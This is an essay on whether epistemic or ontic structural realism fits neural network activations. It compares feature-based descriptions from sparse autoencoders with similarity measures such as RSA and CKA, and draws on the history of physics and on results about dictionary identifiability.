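# Epistemic and Ontic Structural Realism about Neural Network Representations

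## Network activations and the realism debate: the background

Structural realism is the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories are right about how things relate to one another, even where they are wrong about what the things are. The epistemic form concerns what anyone can know, and the ontic form concerns what exists. Both grew out of the history of physics, in which later scientists have often kept an equation but rejected the entities its inventor thought it described.

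A similar issue arises with artificial neural networks. A trained network turns every input into long lists of numbers, which researchers describe in two ways. They can record how similar the lists for different inputs are, or they can try to name the individual properties that the network tracks, such as "this text is in French", and find what in the lists stands for each. Structural realism about networks concerns whether the second description adds anything true, or anything knowable, to the first.

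### Activations and features

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units (also called neurons) that each hold one number at a time. To compute its number, a unit multiplies the numbers in the previous layer by learned weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A layer's activation vector is the ordered list of numbers its units hold for one input. For a layer of 1,000 units, this vector is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space called the activation space. The native axes of this space are its coordinate axes, one for each unit. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activation vectors change with the input.

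Most large language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). For each token, a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream from the first layer to the last. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, so the residual stream is a natural place to look for what the model has computed so far.

Early interpretability researchers hoped that each unit would stand for one property of the input. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues recall in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that some units in image classifiers did seem to encode *red* or *vertical edge*. Many other units turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different kinds of thing. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that this fits theoretical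 work from as early as 1981, which suggested that a network's representations need not line up with single units.

Researchers therefore turned from units to directions. If v is a vector of length one in activation space and a is an activation vector, the inner product v·a measures how far a extends along v. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode a given property as a feature direction v, such that v·a varies systematically with the property. A feature direction may coincide with the axis of a single unit, but it usually involves many units.

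The superposition hypothesis explains why polysemantic units should be common. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Two directions picked at random have a typical inner product of about 0.03. A network that uses almost perpendicular directions can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions. These features interfere with each other slightly, but this does little harm as long as few are active at once.

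A sparse autoencoder is a method for recovering such directions. It is a second, smaller network, which researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. It turns each activation vector a into a long list of numbers f₁ to fₘ, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds a as a weighted sum of learned directions d₁ to dₘ. In the basic version, training minimises

‖a − (f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ)‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ),

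where no f is negative and every d has length one. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once. The learned directions are the dictionary, and researchers label each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most. They also choose m and λ themselves, and the choice matters. With different settings the method yields more or fewer entries, at a finer or coarser grain, a phenomenon that goes by the name of feature splitting. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers have no principled basis for preferring one of the resulting decompositions.

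The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) separates four uses of it: a single neuron, a linear direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork responsible for some behaviour). People also use it both for the part of the network that does the representing, which philosophers call the vehicle, and for the property represented, which they call the content. The dispute here is about vehicles. For example, it concerns whether one particular direction in a network is *the* direction for French, not whether some texts are in French.

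Feature realists think there is such a direction, or at least that a network has a definite set of individual features which a good enough method would find. An Alignment Forum post, *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, explains that on the most ambitious version of this view, a large enough catalogue of features would be a complete description of the model. Philosophers have begun to build on the same picture. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) holds that a model reaches the first level of understanding, conceptual understanding, when it forms features as directions. That account needs restating if there is no fact about which directions are the features.

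Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, proposes that both directions in a transformer's activation space and distances between activations carry content. Tools such as representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) measure distances and similarities, which researchers can compute for any set of inputs without naming any features.

### The ether and the equations

Scientific realists believe in the unobservable entities that our most successful theories posit, such as electrons, fields and black holes. Their best-known argument is the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous. They argue that theories predict new phenomena with great accuracy, and that this success would be a miracle if the theories were not at least approximately true. Critics reply that nobody can judge how likely a successful theory is to be true without knowing what proportion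 of candidate theories are true, and that nobody knows this.

The more damaging objection is historical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes Larry Laudan's 1981 argument that many past theories were empirically successful even though, according to current science, their central terms refer to nothing. Our own theories are no different in kind, so by induction we should expect our successors to discard our entities too. This argument is known as the pessimistic induction. Realists usually answer by restricting their claim to mature theories that made novel predictions, but the ether theory of light and the caloric theory of heat, which treated heat as a fluid, both meet those criteria.

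John Worrall proposed a way out in 1989, and his example was the ether. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel held that light is a vibration in an elastic solid that fills all space. From this picture he obtained equations for what happens when light strikes the boundary between two transparent materials, such as air and glass. Let i be the angle at which the ray arrives and r the angle at which it continues, both measured from the perpendicular. For light polarised in the plane of the ray's path, the ratio of the reflected amplitude to the incoming one is

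tan(i − r) / tan(i + r),

and for light polarised at right angles to that plane it is sin(i − r) / sin(i + r), leaving aside conventions about sign. Some forty years later James Clerk Maxwell described light as a disturbance in the electromagnetic field. There is no elastic solid in the theory that physicists took over from him. Yet the same equations follow from it, with the amplitudes now belonging to an oscillating electric field where Fresnel had put the motions of the ether.

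Worrall argued that more than the observable results carried over from the old theory to the new one, but less than the full theory. The continuity, he wrote, "is one of form or structure, not of content". He concluded that we should believe what our best theories tell us about structure and withhold belief from what they say about the things that have that structure. On this view, the success of a theory is no miracle, because the theory gets the structure right. The pessimistic induction also has less force, because theory change discards only the parts we should not have believed anyway.

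Stathis Psillos, a defender of standard realism, replied that Fresnel had been talking about the electromagnetic field but had described it badly. Worrall thinks this misses the difficulty. Even if "ether" and "field" name the same thing, an elastic solid and an immaterial field are so different that Fresnel's success did not justify his account of what light is. A separate worry of Psillos's, which Stemeroff (2022) takes up, is harder to dismiss. Scientists might keep old equations for convenience, in which case the equations' survival would be a fact about scientific practice and no sign of truth. A structural realist has to show that the retained structure helped produce the successful predictions. This is easy in Fresnel's case, since anyone predicting the reflected light uses his equations.

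The word "structure" has a fairly exact meaning in much of this debate. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, define a structure as a set U of objects together with a list R of relations on them. Two structures are isomorphic if a one-to-one mapping between their objects preserves all the relations. Three people of different heights under "taller than" and three books of different prices under "more expensive than" have the same structure, even though the objects and relations differ. For a network layer, U can be a set of inputs and R the similarity relations among their activation vectors.

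Worrall's paper left it unclear whether the relata (the things that stand in the relations) have natures we cannot know or have no natures at all. Ladyman (1998), in *What is structural realism?*, separated the two readings and argued for the second. According to epistemic structural realism, we can know the relations among unobservable things but must suspend judgement about what those things are like in themselves. According to ontic structural realism, the relations are all there is, or are more basic than the things they relate.

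### Two researchers, one table of similarities

Carried over to networks, the lists of features take the place of the ether and the similarities take the place of Fresnel's equations. A toy case shows what a disagreement would look like. Suppose a layer has two units, and three inputs produce the activation vectors (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The table of their inner products, the Gram matrix, is

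| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Input 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Input 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

One researcher takes the native axes to be the feature directions, so the first input has a lot of one property and a little of another, the second has the reverse, and the third has equal amounts of both. A colleague takes the features to lie along the diagonals, so all three inputs have the same amount of one property, 2√2, and differ only in the other, with values of √2, −√2 and 0. The colleague's axes are the first researcher's rotated by 45 degrees, and rotation preserves inner products, so the two agree on every entry in the table and every distance between inputs. They still disagree about what the network represents, which raises the question of whether one of them is wrong.

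A feature realist says that at least one of them is wrong. On the epistemic view, one of them may well be wrong, but the relational structure is all anyone can know, and it does not favour either. On the ontic view, there is no further fact about feature directions for them to be wrong about, or none independent of the structure they agree on.

Williams and colleagues challenge the assumption of a "One True Decomposition" and recommend explanatory pluralism, which fits none of these positions neatly. On this view, different decompositions serve different aims, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. They compare this to biology, where nobody asks whether the cell or the organ is the correct level of analysis. Pluralism works well for feature splitting, since a coarse entry and the finer ones it splits into can all be real at different levels. It helps less with the two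 researchers above, whose descriptions are at the same level and cut across each other.

The parallel with physics is also imperfect. Fresnel could not observe the ether, whereas anyone with a copy of a network can read the exact value of every activation. We cannot tell from those values alone which directions, if any, are the features, so the epistemic view has to hold that this is what we don't know. A feature realist will want to choose between the candidate directions by experiment, pushing the activations along each in turn to see which changes the network's output in a way that makes sense. This test draws on what later layers do with the vector, which the similarity table does not contain, but a structuralist may answer that this is simply more structure.

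### Who has applied structural realism to networks

Hardly anyone has defended the epistemic or the ontic view of network activations under either name, and both positions are largely reconstructions from related arguments. Machine-learning authors who invoke structural realism usually use it for other purposes. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) appeals to it, by way of Henri Poincaré and Moritz Schlick, to support an account of truth in terms of invariant mechanisms. The forum post *An Ontology of Representations* compares the claim that capable networks converge on shared representations with convergent realism, the doctrine that successive scientific theories approach the truth. Its author doubts that such convergence would reveal the world's own structure, since the training data all come through human instruments and theories. That question concerns how a network relates to the world,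 and answering it would not settle whether the network has a definite list of features.

Majid Davoody Beni has connected structural realism and neural networks more closely than most, using activation spaces to defend realism about science in general. In *Cognitive Structural Realism* (2019), Beni tries to explain how the abstract structures of scientific theories can connect to a physical world by identifying them with structures embodied in cognitive mechanisms. In the blog post *Introducing Cognitive Structures*, Beni borrows the philosopher Paul Churchland's idea of a theory as a map in the activation space of a neural network. Better theories absorb the less precise maps of their predecessors, which supplies the continuity that the pessimistic induction seems to rule out. Beni grants that artificial networks may be too unlike brains to support the argument and turns to computational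 neuroscience instead. The defence assumes that activation spaces have a structure worth preserving, and it offers no test for whether a direction within one of them is a real feature.

The nearest thing to a survey of opinion is *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025), which examines the structuralist positions that machine-learning researchers implicitly adopt. Culcu searched a database, screened the results down to 27 papers and then to ten, and analysed five in detail. He classified each paper by whether it treats components such as neurons and features as existing in their own right, whether it treats structure as discovered or imposed, and, if discovered, whether it treats that structure as an empirical pattern or an abstract mathematical object. Three papers were structural idealist, meaning that they treat structures as human constructs that serve prediction and organisation.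 One was eliminative structuralist, one was non-eliminative, and none was structural realist.

That zero is weak evidence about the field and partly a result of the labels. Culcu reserves "structural realism" for the view that structures exist independently in nature and science discovers them. Culcu classifies the view that only structures exist and entities are mere nodes as eliminative structuralism, though it is close to a strong ontic view. One of the five papers was put in that category. No second reader checked the classifications, and Culcu chose the papers partly because they were readable without specialist knowledge. The five are Zachary Lipton's essay on the meaning of interpretability, a survey of interpretability methods, a discussion of machine learning and realism, a paper on ontology reasoning with neural networks and a review of explainable reinforcement learning. None is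 a study of representational geometry, the pattern of distances or similarities among activation vectors, which is central to the dispute between the two researchers.

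## What representational similarity measures record and what they ignore

In the toy case, two researchers agreed on a network's entire Gram matrix but disagreed about its features. This was possible because the Gram matrix preserves only part of the information in the activations.

### From activations to a table of similarities

Suppose a researcher runs n inputs through a network and records the activation vectors of one layer, which has p units. The data matrix X has a row for each input and a column for each unit. Each row is an activation vector, and each column lists one unit's responses to all the inputs. With three inputs and two units, X might be

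| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 1 |

In this notation the Gram matrix, or table of inner products, is XXᵀ, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The dissimilarity matrix instead holds a distance for each pair of inputs. If this is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the Gram matrix K determines it, because

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

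Here inputs 1 and 2 are √2 (about 1.41) apart, and each is at distance 1 from input 3. To recover the inner products from the distances, we also need to know where the origin is, because adding the same vector to every row changes the inner products but not the distances.

Both tables are n by n however many units the layer has, so we can use them to compare a layer of 500 units with one of 2,000, or a network with a brain. Comparing the data matrices directly would fail even for layers of the same width. The order of a network's units is arbitrary, but shuffling the columns of X produces a matrix that no longer matches the original entry by entry (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021, *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*).

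### A philosophical objection and its answer

Philosophers encountered this problem in the early 1990s. Paul Churchland had proposed that the content of a network's state depends on the state's position in activation space, a view that Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore called state-space semantics. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, traces how the view developed. In some of Churchland's early examples, each axis stood for a property, such as the amount of light in one band of wavelengths, and a point's coordinates showed how much of each property the input had.

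Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that this gives us no way to compare two people, or two networks. Positions in two spaces are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions, and the relevant dimensions here are semantic. Churchland would therefore need to explain when a dimension of one space means the same as a dimension of another, a problem they called "just the old semantic identity problem back again".

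In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), a conference paper which they expanded in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell accepted that the content of a point depends on its relations to other points, but denied that we have to match the two networks' axes before comparing those relations. Their method presents the same inputs to both networks, computes the Euclidean distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network, and correlates the two lists of distances.

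Laakso and Cottrell tried their measure on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four numerical encodings, which they likened to the sensory systems of different species. Networks with the same encoding but different random starting weights had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were above 0.8 for three of the encodings and lower for the fourth, which numbered the samples in order. Two of the first three encodings were almost perfectly correlated with each other before any training, which weakens the result across encodings.

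In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of units in the middle layer from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, correlations between networks with the same encoding averaged 0.93. Their correlations with the input patterns averaged only 0.23 for the main encoding, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs. The correlation between networks with different encodings was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training.

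Churchland adopted their method and came to hold that content depends on where points lie relative to one another. In later experiments on face recognition, Townsend found that these relative positions can vary between networks.

Laakso and Cottrell showed that we can compare the spaces of different networks. Their method labels each point with the input that produced it, so it relies on the identity of the inputs, whereas Churchland's early account relied on the identity of the axes. The method does not show that two points in matching positions have the same content, because state-space semantics assumes this.

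### RSA and linear CKA

Ten years later neuroscientists introduced a very similar procedure. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed RSA as a way to relate brain recordings to computational models, where researchers would otherwise have to work out which unit of a model corresponds to which recording channel. The researcher chooses a set of inputs, measures the responses of both systems and builds a dissimilarity matrix D for each. Because D is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, all its information lies in the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal. The score is the correlation between the two lists of entries:

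RSA(X, Y) = ρ(upper D(X), upper D(Y)).

Here ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank. A score of 1 means both systems put the pairs of inputs in the same order, from most to least alike.

Linear CKA compares Gram matrices. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks, and according to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) it is now one of the most widely used measures. The first step is to centre the data by subtracting from each column its mean, so that every unit has an average response of zero. With K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ computed from the centred data,

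CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all the entries. This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, with each read as one long list of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 exactly when one centred Gram matrix is a multiple of the other. The numerator also equals the sum of the squared inner products between every column of X and every column of Y. So CKA takes every unit into account, but never pairs a unit in one network with a partner in the other.

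RSA and linear CKA give different scores when we compare the two-unit layer above with a one-unit layer that responds to the three inputs with 1, 0 and 1. The distances for the input pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are 1.41, 1 and 1 in the two-unit layer and 1, 0 and 1 in the one-unit layer. RSA with Spearman's correlation gives 0.5 and linear CKA gives 0.79, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

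Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) point out in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that RSA leaves the choice of distance and correlation to the analyst, while linear CKA fixes the corresponding choices by definition. The choice of distance can change which activation vectors count as most similar. For example, (1, 0) is closer to (0, 1) than to (3, 0) by Euclidean distance. But cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, so the cosine distance between (1, 0) and (3, 0) is zero.

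With either measure, the analyst must also choose the inputs and whether to group them into categories. Khaous and Wisniewski tested how much these choices matter, using speech in fifteen languages. They compared how various systems arrange vowel categories with how the vowels' acoustics arrange them, which they could measure independently of the systems. The gap of interest, between trained speech models and simple spectral features, was 0.0545. Swapping some vowel categories for others, while keeping their number fixed, changed this gap by 0.146 on average, whereas going from five categories to twenty-eight changed it by only 0.005. Rankings of models were stable under these choices, but rankings of languages were not. If structure is defined as a set U of objects with relations on them, the researcher has chosen U before applying any measure.

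### What a rotation changes

Rotating activation space amounts to multiplying X by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Reflections and reorderings of the units satisfy the same condition, and all of these together make up the orthogonal transformations. The new Gram matrix is

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ
= XXᵀ.

Nothing in the Gram matrix has changed, so Euclidean distances, cosine distances and linear CKA stay the same too. Rotating the three-input example by 45 degrees gives

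| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Input 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 1.41 |

Inputs 1 and 2 are still 1.41 apart, and each is still at distance 1 from input 3. But the first unit's responses have changed from 1, 0, 1 to 0.71, −0.71, 0. Before the rotation, someone labelling this unit would have looked for what inputs 1 and 3 have in common. Afterwards, the unit does not respond to input 3, and they would look instead for how inputs 1 and 2 differ.

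Conversely, if two data matrices X and Y of equal width have the same Gram matrix, they differ only by a rotation or reflection. The length of any weighted sum of rows depends only on the weights and the inner products among the rows, so corresponding sums in X and Y have equal lengths. Some linear map of activation space onto itself therefore sends each row of X to the corresponding row of Y and preserves all lengths, and every such map is orthogonal. A related result also covers matrices that nearly match. The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between X and Y after the best possible rotation or reflection, and *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) uses the equivalence between this distance and a distance between Gram matrices.

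The Gram matrix discards only how the set of activation vectors is oriented relative to the native axes, so it keeps what a linear readout could extract. If the direction w separates French texts from other texts in X, then Qᵀw separates them in XQ, because XQQᵀw = Xw. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* makes a similar point about the full distance matrix, which captures the information available to any linear decoder.

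This is compatible with feature realism, because the shape of the cloud may itself favour certain directions. For example, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error and sparsity penalty do not change if we rotate the activations and the dictionary together, so rotating the best dictionary for X gives the best dictionary for XQ, with the same entries active on the same inputs. A rotation-invariant measure gives the native axes no special role, but the relational structure it records may still pick out a set of feature directions.

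### Choosing what counts as structure

The invariance group of a measure is the set of transformations that don't change its score. A set of transformations is a group if applying one member after another always gives a member of the set, and every member has an inverse in the set that undoes it. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define two representations as equivalent under a group if some member of it turns one data matrix into the other. They list six groups that researchers commonly use.

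| Transformations | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Reordering the units | Distances and angles, and each unit's list of responses |
| Orthogonal transformations | Distances and angles |
| Scaling everything by one factor | Angles, and the ratios between distances |
| Adding one vector to every row | Distances, but not angles measured from the origin |
| Invertible linear maps | Which activation vectors are weighted sums of which others |
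| Invertible linear maps combined with adding a vector | Whether a flat boundary can separate two sets of inputs |

Linear CKA ignores orthogonal transformations, uniform scaling and, because it centres the data, the addition of a constant vector. It ignores no other differences, because a score of 1 requires the centred Gram matrices to be proportional, and by the converse above the data can then differ only in these ways. Stretching a single axis changes the score, and so does duplicating a unit, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes.

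The group of transformations that leave RSA unchanged depends on the distance used. Many neuroscientists use one minus the Pearson correlation across units, which involves subtracting each activation vector's average over the units from that vector. Rotation can change that average, so this version of RSA is not invariant to rotation.

In 1872 the mathematician Felix Klein used groups in the same way to define geometry. His *A comparative review of recent researches in geometry* defines geometric properties as those unchanged by motions, reflections and uniform changes of size, which together form what he called the principal group. The same group, in p dimensions instead of three, is the invariance group of linear CKA. A researcher who relies on CKA in effect treats the Euclidean shape of the cloud as structure and everything else as a matter of notation.

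Klein also observed that a larger group of transformations preserves fewer properties, and that the lost properties reappear as relations to an extra figure that we hold fixed. For example, if we ignore rotations, a unit's responses are properties of the cloud together with the native axes, not of the cloud alone.

Klein thought the choice of group "quite arbitrary", with every choice yielding an equally good geometry. Hermann Weyl, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the pioneers of structuralism about science, let mathematicians choose the group freely but thought physicists had to find out which one nature has. *Weyl's search for a difference between 'physical' and 'mathematical' automorphisms* (Scholz, 2015) examines a talk from the late 1940s in which Weyl explained objectivity as invariance under a group of automorphisms, the transformations that preserve a domain's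 structure. Weyl recommended starting from the group, since we seldom know in advance which relations are basic. He did not count uniform enlargement among the automorphisms of the physical world, for example, even though it preserves every relation that we can define from congruence (sameness of size and shape).

Structural realists about neural networks need a reason like Weyl's for choosing a particular group of transformations. If the choice were as free as Klein allowed, "structure" in the claim "only the structure can be known" would mean whatever the researcher had decided not to ignore.

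Kornblith and colleagues do offer reasons of this kind, in response to an argument by Maithra Raghu and colleagues for ignoring all invertible linear maps. If we replace the activations X with XA and the next layer's weights W with A⁻¹W, the product XW stays the same, and so does everything the network computes from it. Kornblith and colleagues replied that a measure that ignores all these maps is useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, because it then gives the same score to every data matrix of full rank (one with no row that is a weighted sum of the others).

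Their other reasons concern training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, is sensitive to stretching. In the simplest networks, it learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks with different random starting weights also end up with similar directions of greatest variation, which suggests that the relative amounts of variation along different directions are not arbitrary. By contrast, if the distribution of starting weights has no preferred direction, applying a fixed rotation to the activations during training leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged.

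This makes a good case against ignoring more than rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. The case for ignoring all three is weaker, because it depends on the symmetry of the starting weights and does not show that a trained network's axes are insignificant. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Treating rotated copies of these embeddings as equivalent makes no sense. CKA would still give such an embedding and its rotated copy a score of 1, so a perfect score is no evidence that the axes lack meaning.

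## The epistemic view: only the similarity structure can be known

A perfect CKA score does not show which directions in a network are its features. According to the epistemic view, nothing else in the activations can show this either, so we can know how similar the activation vectors are to one another but not which feature directions underlie those similarities.

Frigg and Votsis distinguish two versions of epistemic structural realism. The direct version allows full knowledge of whatever we can observe, while the indirect version holds that we observe only our own sense data, so even chairs count as unobservable. The direct version suits networks better, since researchers can observe the activations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of epistemic structural realism also assume that there are individual things, and that these are more basic than the relations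 among them. Someone who held this view about networks would grant that the features exist and deny only that we can tell which they are.

### Three grades of ignorance

The Encyclopedia lists three grades of the view, which put progressively more out of reach.

In the mildest version of the epistemic view, we cannot know the individuals that make up the structure of the world, but we can know their properties and relations. Researchers could then learn that a network has a feature that is active on French text and rarely occurs together with the one for German, without learning which direction in activation space the French feature is.

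A stricter grade also rules out knowledge of intrinsic properties, leaving only knowledge of relations. Researchers could know that the network treats two French texts as more alike than a French text and a German one, and by how much, but not whether a single feature is responsible. The Gram matrix records these similarities. Here, "the epistemic view" refers to this stricter grade.

Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap held the strictest version of this view in the 1920s. They thought that science reveals only the formal properties of relations, such as whether a relation is transitive, and not the relations themselves. On this version, we would know that some symmetric relation connects a network's inputs in a certain pattern, but not that the relation is similarity of activation. This is hard to motivate for networks. Russell argued that we know physical objects only through the perceptions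 they cause, so we have to infer the relations among objects from the relations among perceptions. But researchers compute the inner products from activations they have read, so they know which relation they have measured.

### The argument from rival lists

The main argument for the epistemic view has four steps:

1. The evidence for a list of features consists of activations over a set of inputs.
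2. Many different lists fit that evidence equally well.
3. What these lists share is the similarity structure of the activations.
4. So the similarity structure is all we know.

A simple algebraic argument in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) supports the second premise. Suppose an autoencoder turns x into a code r(x) and rebuilds x as q(r(x)). For any invertible transformation T of the codes, a second autoencoder can use the code T⁻¹(r(x)) and produce identical reconstructions by applying T and then q. One autoencoder's code may have one entry for speech and one for music, while the other's mixes speech and music in both entries.

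Joshi and colleagues connect this to structural realism. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence fixes its value. In their view, identifiability results always single out a class of equivalent descriptions, never a set of hidden entities, and we learn only what stays the same across that class.

Sparse autoencoders are less permissive, because most ways of remixing a code make it less sparse. In the toy case of the two researchers, the activation vectors were (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). Rebuilding them from the native axes takes coefficients that add up to 12. The diagonals need three entries, since no coefficient may be negative, but their coefficients add up to only 11.3, so the sparsity penalty favours the colleague's diagonals. A third dictionary, whose three entries point straight at the three inputs, lowers the total to 9.2, but it merely restates the data. Garfinkle and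 Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, note that excluding such trivial solutions requires an upper limit on the size of the dictionary. Sparsity can therefore rank rival dictionaries, but the ranking means little unless there are far more data points than entries.

### Changing only the random seed

Real dictionaries are trained on far more data points than they have entries. If a network has a single list of features and sparse autoencoders can find it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same features, whatever random weights they start from.

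Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 entries each on the output of one layer's feedforward block, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each entry has two directions, one for detecting the feature and one for rebuilding the activation. For each kind of direction, Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of the two autoencoders one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

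Only 42% of the entries were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the entries in each appeared in none of the others. With a dictionary of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the shared portion fell to 30%. The matching rule was not especially strict, since a cosine of 0.7 allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart. Some of the unshared entries had clear interpretations, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

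Other results are more favourable to feature realism. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, found an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched entries on language-model activations. They used TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest coefficients for each input, as Paulo and Belrose did in their main experiments. The two results are compatible, because an average can be high even if many pairs fall below a threshold. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger dictionaries.

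Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues ran the largest test in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each entry reappeared in the other 95, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of the entries were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off. The basic type of autoencoder had 81% stable entries and almost no unstable ones, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

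Removing the stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, the stable share fell sharply, so stability is not just a product of the method. Automatically generated explanations still scored well on the random network, so their scores are a poor guide to whether a feature is real.

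So the second premise is true of part of the list and doubtful for the rest. Even where the dictionaries agree, they may not agree about which features an input has. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, compared TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M and found an average similarity of 0.81 between matched entries. But of the entries that either autoencoder used for a given input, both used only about 40%. They also proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the same activations equally accurately while using different entries.

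### When there is only one list

The strongest objection to the argument comes from theorems that guarantee a unique list under stated assumptions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved one for sparse coding, the problem that sparse autoencoders try to solve. Let D be a dictionary with m directions as its columns, and suppose every activation vector is a = Df, where the code f has at most k nonzero entries. The theorem needs three assumptions:

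- The model is exact, so there is no noise and no code has more than k nonzero entries.
- D satisfies the spark condition: if Df = Df′ for two codes with at most k nonzero entries each, then f = f′.
- The data contain enough varied examples of every combination of k features.

Any dictionary of m directions that reconstructs all the data with equally sparse codes must then be D with its columns reordered and rescaled.

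The proof is short when k = 1. Each activation vector then lies along a single column of D, so a rival dictionary must have a column along the same line. The spark condition prevents two columns of D from sharing a line, so the rival must have a separate column for each, which accounts for all of its columns. For larger k, activation vectors that use the same k features span a k-dimensional subspace, and the feature directions lie where these subspaces intersect.

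This theorem threatens the contrast between features and structure that the epistemic view depends on. Rotating the activations leaves the codes unchanged, so if the assumptions hold, someone who knew only the similarity structure, as given by the Gram matrix, could work out which features are active on which inputs, apart from the features' order and scale.

Defenders of the epistemic view can reply that the activations do not establish the theorem's assumptions. The first assumption is that the activations are sparse combinations of a fixed set of directions, which is close to what feature realists are trying to show. Real autoencoders also fit only approximately, and about 11% of the variance remained unexplained in the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues. Garfinkle and Hillar extended the theorem to noisy data, where errors in the recovered directions grow in proportion to the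 noise. They also extended it to dictionaries that are somewhat too large, though the guarantee may then cover only some of the original entries. They point out that checking the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large dictionary.

The data requirement is even harder to meet. In one version of the theorem, k + 1 random examples of each combination of k entries are enough. With 16,384 entries and k = 64, there are about 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) reports that work on sparse autoencoders assumes the method finds the model's true feature basis, but that none of the papers it audited formally stated this assumption.

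Still, these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and experiments on data with a known list of directions suggest that seed dependence is weak evidence against a unique list. Nelson and colleagues generated data from 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. Ordinary TopK autoencoders disagreed, with an average similarity of 0.61 between matched entries, partly because they cannot represent the negative coefficients in these data. A modified version allowed negative coefficients, discouraged overlap between entries used together and computed its codes in several steps. With about 80 million examples, it reached an average similarity of 0.999. So two autoencoders can disagree even when there is a single right answer that a better method would find.

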